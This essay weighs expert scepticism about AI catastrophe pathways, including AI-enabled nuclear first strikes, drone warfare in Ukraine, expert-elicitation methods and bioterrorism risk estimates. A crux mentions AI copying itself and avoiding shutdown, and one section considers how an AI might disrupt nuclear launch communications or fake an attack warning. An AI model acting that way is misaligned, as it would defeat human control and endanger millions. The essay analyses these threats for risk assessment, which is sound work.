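Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A *splendid first strike* is an attack that removes this ability completely. In a March 2026 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to attempt one. An attacker could destroy all the victim's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it fires back. They think AI could help with all three but probably couldn't make any of them reliable enough for an attacker to risk.

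Submarines are the hardest target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that software can't fully make up for a faint signal in a noisy ocean, because a system that misses fewer submarines also raises more false alarms. He also argues that sensors are easier to install and protect near home, so Russia and China can use them to guard their own submarines before the United States can use them to hunt there. The argument about noise is close to a physical law, but the one about geography is less durable because it assumes that the two sides' technology improves at about the same pace.

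The doubters have one historical reason for caution. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s through the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy never came close to finding them all at once, but anyone who confidently said that submarines couldn't be tracked would have been wrong about the Soviet fleet for years.

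Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to sorting through huge numbers of satellite images, and Winter-Levy thinks it could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. War on the Rocks summarizes a contrary argument by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson that there are too few pictures of launchers to train a system to tell them from ordinary trucks. This objection could weaken as AI learns from fewer examples. The defender's cheap countermeasures are likely to stay effective longer. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

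### What a 95% or 99% effective strike leaves

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average 15 weapons survive, or three if the chance is 99%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no weapon survives is about one in five million (0.95³⁰⁰) in the first case and about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) in the second. To be 99% sure of destroying all 300, the attacker would need to keep the chance of missing each one to about one in 30,000.

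Weapons on the same submarine survive or sink together, which changes the odds. If the 300 weapons are split evenly among five submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, there is a 77% chance that no weapons survive and a 23% chance that at least 60 do. The average number of survivors is still 15, so a leader can learn very little about the risk from the average.

Missile defence could stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each missile, it has a 73% chance of stopping all the missiles in an attack of three, a 21% chance with 15, and less than 1% with 60. Real systems perform far worse than that against a large attack. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

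Strategists disagree about how much it matters if some nuclear weapons survive a first strike. Many academics think a strike that leaves even 10% of a large arsenal is pointless, because those weapons would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A submarine officer can help estimate how many weapons would survive, but how many a president would accept is a political question.

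### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that computers have already weakened both of the main ways to protect nuclear weapons, because accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos and better sensors make weapons harder to hide. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that large numbers of AI-equipped underwater vehicles might one day expose missile submarines too.

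Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the boldest version of the argument. He says cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes so far. If it costs $10 million to stop a missile that costs $1 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the other side has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which could make thousands of radar satellites, underwater drones and orbital interceptors affordable.

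Pimpale's own figures only partly support a tenfold cut in costs. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, overheads about 21%, and production and launch 31% to 51%. Even if AI did all the research, development and office work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, so the rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale replies that production also involves a lot of engineering work, and that parts such as star trackers, which measure the direction a satellite is facing, are expensive mainly because of testing and small orders. That may be right, but a satellite manufacturer would be better placed to check it than Pimpale, who has worked on AI evaluations.

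The forecast also depends on the victim reacting too slowly. Other countries would see thousands of new satellites and probably respond. Winter-Levy is more worried about a sudden improvement in how well AI analyses data a state already collects, because rivals might not notice it. He and Lalwani say their conclusions could change if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, so their doubt rests partly on a forecast of AI progress.

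### The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on the threat to deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They suggest that a superintelligence could make the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher or perfect missile defence, and so give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. They don't assess how difficult each of these would be.

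"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that comes close to achieving dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with AI training to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that fear of sabotage would stop states from racing for dominance.

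Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that nobody could say exactly when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack, so each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might strike by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also stresses how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, none of which would let one state disarm another. His experience is more useful for judging how states behave in a crisis than for judging how fast AI will improve.

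Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race creates these dangers with or without their proposal. They would treat fully automated AI research as a warning line, and point out that deterrence against cyberattacks works without precise lines. They are right that states would fear a rival's superintelligence anyway. But a doctrine that makes sabotage normal also gives nervous governments more chances to misjudge each other, and the reply doesn't remove that problem.

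The dispute matters for anyone weighing officers' doubts because leaders could start a war over a disarming strike that would never have worked. If they believe one is coming, they might attack early or prepare to launch at the first warning. Even if an officer shows that submarines will stay hard to find at sea, this lowers the risk of war only to the extent that leaders on both sides believe it.

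### What the 2022 argument about drones said

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test whether drones favour attackers, help weak armies against strong ones and reduce the need for ground troops, as some experts thought before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They describe air war as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are one more means of finding. They concluded that drones are easy to attack from the air and the ground, need costly equipment and trained operators, and can't hit what an enemy has hidden well.

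*Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, published that July by four of the same researchers (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), made it clearer that their criticism was aimed at medium-altitude long-endurance drones, which are large aircraft that can stay up for many hours. The drones that later dominated the front in Ukraine were mostly small, cheap and expendable.

Pettyjohn's *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) found that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not decide who won in Ukraine. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the argument that drones can't take or hold ground.

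### What happened in Ukraine by late 2026

*Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian troops between 1 January and 25 October, about 1,000 a day. The monthly total ranged from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. A government agency checks each hit on video, but Ukraine has an interest in a high number, and a video may not show whether a soldier was already wounded. Even if the true figure were half as large, few people in 2022 expected drones to cause losses on that scale. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who wants an "Army of Robots", as saying that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes.

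Production has grown quickly too. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. (That is an increase of about 270%, so the headline overstates it.)

Defences have also improved. Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025 but rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia turned increasingly to faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine developed drones to intercept them (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*). By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). President Zelenskyy said captured documents showed that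 Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

By 6 December, Ukraine was shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief as calling the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". Raising the rate from 55% to 80% cuts the number that get through from 45 to 20 in every 100, but Russia can cancel that gain by launching two and a quarter times as many drones.

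Ukraine also shot down a record 24,000 small Russian copter drones in August, or one a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*).

### What the drone sceptics got right and wrong

The sceptics were right that drones are vulnerable and that armies would learn to hide from them and shoot them down. Drones haven't won the war for either side, and whether they favour the attacker depends on the kind of fighting. On the ground they may even favour the defender, since troops who gather for an attack are easy to find. In the long-range air war, they let the attacker wear down expensive defences.

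They misjudged the number and price of drones. Like the British experts who pictured the V-2 as a solid-fuel rocket, they judged a familiar kind of machine, and cheaper drones turned out to matter more. An army can lose thousands of small drones a day and keep fighting if its factories replace them. A recent Modern War Institute article still calls drones a tactical innovation that people mistake for a revolution. That may fairly describe their effect on strategy, but it understates how dangerous the front has become.

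Maas, Matteucci and Cooke made the same mistake in a forecast about catastrophe. They doubted that swarms of autonomous weapons could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They relied partly on a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the next ten years. Ukraine has almost certainly used more than that in a single month. Civilian drone sales, which they also mention, were a better guide, at about 5 million in 2020. They did acknowledge that a war between near-equals could speed up production.

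Their conclusion holds up better than their production estimate. They cite a calculation in which killer drones cost $100 each, half of them succeed, and delivery doubles the price, so that killing 100,000 people costs $40 million. At the same success rate, killing a million would take two million drones, and an attacker would have to get them within range of people in several parts of the world without being stopped. In Ukraine the targets are soldiers close to the front, and whole units are there to prepare, launch and replace the drones.

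The Ukrainian figures don't separate drones that choose their own targets from those that people fly, so they are stronger evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones. If AI could fly most drones without help, the sceptics' point about trained operators would be much weaker. An attacker would still need people or machines to load and move the drones.

### Whether an AI could gain control of weapons

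Nuclear weapons would be hard to seize. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, American nuclear weapons are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, but an advanced AI might interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Lalwani writes that the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, with much duplication. An attacker also can't rehearse against the real network, because even a test might look like the start of a war.

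These protections are more reassuring about an AI that wanted to prevent retaliation than about one that wanted to cause a launch. To prevent retaliation, an AI would have to disable many systems at once, and even then retaliation might follow. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a response, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. To cause a launch, an AI could try to convince people that an attack was under way, which might not require taking over any systems.

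People have stopped machine errors before, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning system that wrongly reported American missiles. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that human oversight is often less reliable than people assume. Operators tend to trust a machine that seems capable, especially when they are short of time, and they may lose the skill to check it. AI also speeds up warning and analysis, which can make leaders feel they have to respond faster.

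In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is useful, but a president could keep it and still base the decision on a false AI assessment. Governments agree less about control of other weapons. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over autonomous weapons and the company's usage policies.

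An AI may also receive control without seizing it. The Federation of American Scientists compares a highly capable AI with broad permissions to an insider who already holds the passwords. Officers know which permissions a system has today and how many people have to confirm an order. They know less about what their successors will hand over once a rival's machines react faster than people can. Fear of a disarming strike could also lead governments to loosen their control over launches. Winter-Levy points out that a state worried about its communications might let lower-ranking officers launch, which protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accident more likely.

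### Why military judgment is hard to score

The military gets unusually quick feedback on drones. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that drones would remain a minor weapon could check that prediction within a few years. Most other judgments in this field concern wars between major powers, which are too rare to test many forecasts.

Exercises only partly fill the gap, because their results depend on the rules someone writes for them. In an American exercise in 2002, the retired general who played the enemy sank much of the simulated US fleet, and the organizers refloated it and continued the exercise. The Federation of American Scientists finds few if any AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis that could show how well such systems work. Simulations may miss how an enemy adapts, and teams that look for weaknesses find only the kinds they can think of.

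Secrecy is another problem because it affects what insiders say as well as what outsiders know. Stefanick notes that states with missile submarines must convince their rivals that the submarines can survive. Suppose a navy would call its submarines safe 95% of the time if they were safe, and 90% of the time if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.1, so the statement is almost no evidence that they are safe. A navy that had learned to track a rival's submarines would have just as much reason to keep that secret. Stefanick's argument about noise deserves more weight than any official assurance, because other specialists can check it without seeing secret records.

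| Question | Who has seen it happen | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| How long can an army fight before supplies run short? | Officers in Russia and Ukraine | Distances, truck numbers, past advances |
| What share of attack drones get through? | Ukrainian air-defence crews | Published counts, which both sides may distort |
| Can a navy follow a missile submarine for weeks? | Submarine crews, mostly in peacetime | The physics of sound in water |
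| Will people question a false nuclear alarm? | A few officers, such as Petrov | A small number of known incidents |
| Can a state destroy a whole nuclear arsenal at once? | Nobody | Calculations and their assumptions |
| How would armed forces cope with an AI planner far better than any human? | Nobody | Almost nothing yet |

A retired submariner who doubts that a disarming strike could work probably knows how often crews lose contact with a submarine they are following. That rate belongs in a calculation like the one about five submarines. The submariner's opinion on whether a president would accept a 23% chance of failure deserves about as much weight as anyone else's.

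## Turning expert doubt into an estimate

Some experts can supply a figure that goes straight into a calculation, such as the rate at which submarine crews lose contact, but most say only that a scenario wouldn't work. The more often the same kind of expert says this about things that turn out to work, the less it should lower an estimate.

### One "no", worked through

Suppose a forecaster gives a step in some pathway a 20% chance of being feasible. Then an expert in the relevant field says it can't be done.

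In a hypothetical set of 100 such steps, 20 are feasible and 80 are not. A habitual doubter says "no" to 90% of the infeasible steps, which is 72, and to 50% of the feasible ones, which is 10. Of the 82 steps that get a "no", 10 are feasible, so a "no" lowers the estimated chance that a step is feasible from 20% to about 12%. A more discerning expert also rejects 72 of the infeasible steps, but only 2 of the feasible ones. Of these 74 rejected steps, 2 are feasible, so this expert's "no" lowers the estimate to just under 3%.

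The two experts would sound the same in an interview. They differ only in how many good ideas they reject, and few people keep a record of that. A forecaster who thinks the expert is equally likely to be either kind should lower the estimate to about 8%. A "no" as reliable as those of Tetlock's political experts would lower it by about as much.

A habitual doubter's "yes" is much more informative than their "no". This expert accepts 10 of the 20 feasible steps and 8 of the 80 infeasible ones, so a "yes" raises the estimated chance that a step is feasible from 20% to 56%. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a well-known sceptic's concession that a step would work than to the same person's rejection of another.

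The starting figure must not already include the experts' doubt. If the 20% came from a survey of virologists, a forecaster who lowers it because a typical virologist says "no" counts the same opinion twice. The new figure applies only to the disputed step, not the whole scenario.

### Five doubters with one assumption

Five "no" answers, even from habitual doubters, are strong evidence that a step is infeasible if the experts reach their views independently. The odds that the step is feasible start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each "no" multiplies them by 50/90. After five, the odds are 0.25 × (5/9)⁵ ≈ 0.013, a probability of about 1.3%.

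But if all five experts rely on the same assumption, such as that the work needs a skilled person at the bench, the first "no" lowers the estimate to 12% and the other four don't change it. If the five rely on two separate arguments between them, the estimate is about 7%.

People who trained together often share assumptions without noticing, as the British rocket experts did when they all pictured solid fuel. It is therefore better to ask experts for their reasons before they hear one another, and then count the reasons instead of the experts. If most of the doubt rests on one assumption, a forecaster will learn more by having someone test it than by finding another expert who doubts the scenario.

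### Scoring experts with test questions

The error rates in these examples are invented. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure experts' reliability, known as *structured expert judgment* or the classical model. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions an analyst needs help with, along with test questions from their own field that have known answers. For each question, they typically give a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one test question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The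 answer was 200, but 48 experts' middle figures averaged 533.

The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration is good if about 90% of the true values fall inside the expert's ranges and about half lie above the middle figures. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrow, so an expert can't score well by always giving very wide ones. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight on the questions that matter, and poor performers may get none.

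In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reviewed 49 such studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their stated probabilities. To check whether weighting helps, the researchers set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Panels with these weights scored higher than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The researchers also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and concluded that luck could explain the differences between experts in only about a fifth of the panels.

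Critics had doubted whether the advantage would hold up in such a test. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that didn't set the weights, and whether it rewards experts for reporting their honest beliefs. According to Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Clemen's own test favoured performance weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early validation studies judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. The newer comparison uses separate questions but still relies on that formula.

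Much of the benefit may not require weighting the experts differently. Cooke and colleagues measured how far each prediction was from the truth. A simple average of the experts' middle figures had errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Weighting therefore reduced the error only slightly further, and this comparison included the questions used to set the weights. Anyone without time to write test questions can still get most of the improvement by asking experts for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

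Forecasters should combine experts' ranges by averaging the probabilities rather than the endpoints. Suppose one engineer is 90% sure that a gearbox maker needs 6 to 12 months to double its output, and another is 90% sure that it needs 36 to 48. Averaging the endpoints gives 21 to 30 months, which both engineers consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities in the estimate, so the forecaster can see that the engineers disagree and should find out why.

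### Test questions for AI scenarios

An evaluator can score experts on the steps of a catastrophe scenario, though not on past AI catastrophes. Good test questions have numerical answers that the experts don't know by heart, and ten or more questions are better than three. Unpublished trial results work well, as the forecasts of the Active Site trial showed.

| Expert | A possible test question |
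|---|---|
| Virologist | What share of participants will finish each task in a trial that hasn't reported yet? |
| Production engineer | How many months did each of ten named factories take to reach full output? |
| Supply officer | What share of a unit's trucks broke down during a month-long exercise? |
| Robot maintenance engineer | How many hours did a fleet of warehouse robots run between failures? |
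| AI researcher | What will the next model score on a test with unpublished questions? |

It would help to have AI researchers answer some of the factory questions and engineers some of the AI questions, since many forecasts depend on both. An expert may deserve a high weight on one subject and none on the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of AI models and found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but separate weights for each subject worked better when a model was reliable on only some subjects.

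We would learn little from these scores about a superintelligence or the end of civilization. Finding good questions, interviewing the experts and analysing their answers competently would also take a lot of work. The effort is probably worthwhile for a step that many routes share, such as keeping a power grid running without people.

### Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how to combine such judgments. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked what a company's capability tests imply about actual risk. He chose one threat model, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He left out states and larger groups, so his result isn't an estimate of all biological risk from AI.

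The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. Righetti estimated these from case studies, comparable events, interviews and a survey. He then asked how the estimates would change if AI passed two thresholds. One is a laboratory trial in which AI raises the success rate of science and engineering graduates by ten percentage points, and the other is a test of planning.

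Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate. The table gives the middle figures, with 90% ranges for the annual chance.

| | Without the AI advance | After both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
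| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and his numbers may have influenced theirs. Their answers also varied so much that some ranges didn't overlap. But the panel included people with different views, among them Kathleen Vogel, the critic of bioweapon threat assessments.

The model's main advantage is that an expert can dispute one number and leave the rest alone. For example, Righetti assumed that graduates would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely, but some reviewers thought this increase too speculative. Without the increase for graduates and less educated people, his central figures give an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of roughly 1%. People with laboratory doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without the AI advance, but only about a fifth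 of it after both thresholds. Expert views on what trained biologists can do therefore matter most for today's estimate, while views on what graduates can learn matter more for the future one.

Righetti warned his reviewers about the multiple-stage fallacy and let them give a final answer that differed from the product of their own numbers. Some still struggled, and one wrote that success in the laboratory and success in the wider operation were "too intertwined" to estimate separately.

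His figure of 14,000 annual deaths is the median of a simulated range that runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. Because the range is so lopsided, the average is probably several times the median, and the average is the figure to use when comparing expected deaths with the cost of a safeguard.

The closest real test so far is the Active Site trial, which found no gain on its core tasks from mid-2025 models. The trial was small, so a ten-point gain is still just within its margin of error, and its participants had less training than the graduates in Righetti's threshold. The result therefore makes his AI scenario less likely for those models, but it is weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

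### Looking for questions that would change minds

Righetti and his reviewers disagreed by less than a factor of two. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different method on people who disagreed much more. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

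The sceptics in this *adversarial collaboration* spent a median of 80 hours on it and the concerned group a median of 31, and participants could summarize each other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited a reason from outside the project, the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Both groups looked for *cruxes*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes these as the questions, mostly with answers by 2030, that would change the participants' estimates of the risk most. In one of its illustrations, a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event happens. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7) has to equal the original 25%, because otherwise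 the person should change the estimate now.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if that happened, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. But learning the answer would probably narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

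Much of the disagreement was about speed and physical obstacles. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and some sceptics expected many tasks to still require people. Tests of AI capabilities cannot settle these questions. Plant engineers and supply planners could help answer them, but the project recruited mainly generalists and AI specialists.

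The participants also said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers did. That is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence, but members of one group may all be waiting for one another to change first.

The exercise can be useful even if the participants don't agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and found that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a winner. The survey included only scholars who had completed their projects, so it missed collaborations that were abandoned.

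### Giving each doubt a review date

A forecaster can also use a crux to decide when to reconsider an expert's doubt. The table lists four doubts, each with a result that would weaken it and a suggested date for reviewing it.

| Doubt | What would weaken it | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|
| Novices rarely finish a long laboratory project, even with AI | A ten-point gain in a trial of current models | When the next large trial reports, or by the end of 2027 |
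| Humanoid robots lack the dexterity for factory work | A car company keeps paying for them on ordinary shifts | Every year until 2035 |
| Robots wear out too fast to multiply | Working lives of several years in daily use | End of 2028 |
| Missile submarines will stay hidden | A navy follows a modern one for weeks in the open ocean | 2030, or after a major advance in sensors |

A new model that does much better on the relevant tests is a reason to review a doubt before the set date, because a trial's results may cover models that companies have already replaced. The doubt about submarines needs reviewing even without a public result, because navies keep such breakthroughs secret.

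Forecasters should also decide in advance how much each result would change their estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts a step at 12% after hearing from the habitual doubter. The forecaster sees a 20% chance that a trial by 2028 will go well for AI, and would raise the estimate to 40% if it does. The estimate must then fall to 5% if the trial goes badly, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 12% (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12). A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success but leave it at 12% after a failure isn't treating the trial as a fair test. Doubters should likewise decide in advance how far a success would raise their estimates.

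### Evidence against a step and lack of evidence for it

A low estimate can mean that an expert has good evidence against something, or only that the expert knows of no evidence for it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a die that has three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Lohn puts the *belief* in rolling a star at 1/6, because one side is known to have one, and its *plausibility* at 4/6, because up to four sides could. Someone who judges from the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

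A reader should therefore ask an expert separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each has some independent evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainder is instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. If both experts have read the same articles, neither calculation applies, and the combined figure should lie between 15% and 20%.

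This distinction helps in deciding where more research would be useful. It is a poor guide to how much to fear a danger, because plausibility is high for any danger that nobody has studied. Lohn writes that large plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policy, but they could do so even for a scenario that someone had just made up.

### When a small probability justifies precaution

A precaution can be worthwhile even when an expert's doubt is sound, provided the harm it would prevent on average outweighs its cost. Righetti values the additional deaths after AI passes both thresholds at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $10 billion a year, or $100 million to a sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller. Both should support the safeguard if it costs $50 million. At $5 billion, the sceptic should oppose it, and the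 two need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is right for cheap measures such as testing AI models or screening DNA orders, whose expected benefits would far exceed their costs at either probability. But the difference matters for a measure as costly as halting a whole industry, because the expected benefit would be 25 times greater at 25% than at 1%. Righetti similarly thinks his own estimate calls for "action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to making seatbelts compulsory instead of banning cars.

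Precautions that produce information are often the best value. Szilard's £2,000 search for a chain reaction would have been one, and a trial measuring how much AI helps trained biologists would be another today.

A small probability of disaster is a poor reason to take a precaution that creates its own danger. For example, a government that attacks a rival's data centres because of a 1% chance of disaster may raise the risk of nuclear war by more than one percentage point. Guarding against a particular step also prevents no harm if an expert is right that the step is impossible.

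The main objection is that this reasoning can justify any fear, since a large enough imagined harm outweighs any small probability. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause an unimaginable number of deaths unless you hand over your wallet, and the calculation seems to favor paying even if the threat has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real.

One reply is that the stranger's claim gives no reason to think paying would prevent deaths rather than cause them, and without evidence either way the two possibilities cancel out. An AI scenario should get more weight than that only if someone has described a pathway, experts have examined its steps, and at least one route remains open. Its estimated probability must also be able to fall in response to evidence. RAND's finding that today's nuclear weapons would leave survivors should lead people to spend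 less on preventing extinction from nuclear war, though not on preventing nuclear war itself.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because there is no exact probability below which a danger is too unlikely to act on. Very small estimates are also unreliable, since they can change enormously with the wording of the question. Multiplying such an estimate by eight billion lives adds no information. If a decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody has evidence to distinguish the two, it is better to choose precautions that also help against more likely dangers. Disease surveillance, for instance, is useful in natural pandemics even if nobody ever uses AI to start one.
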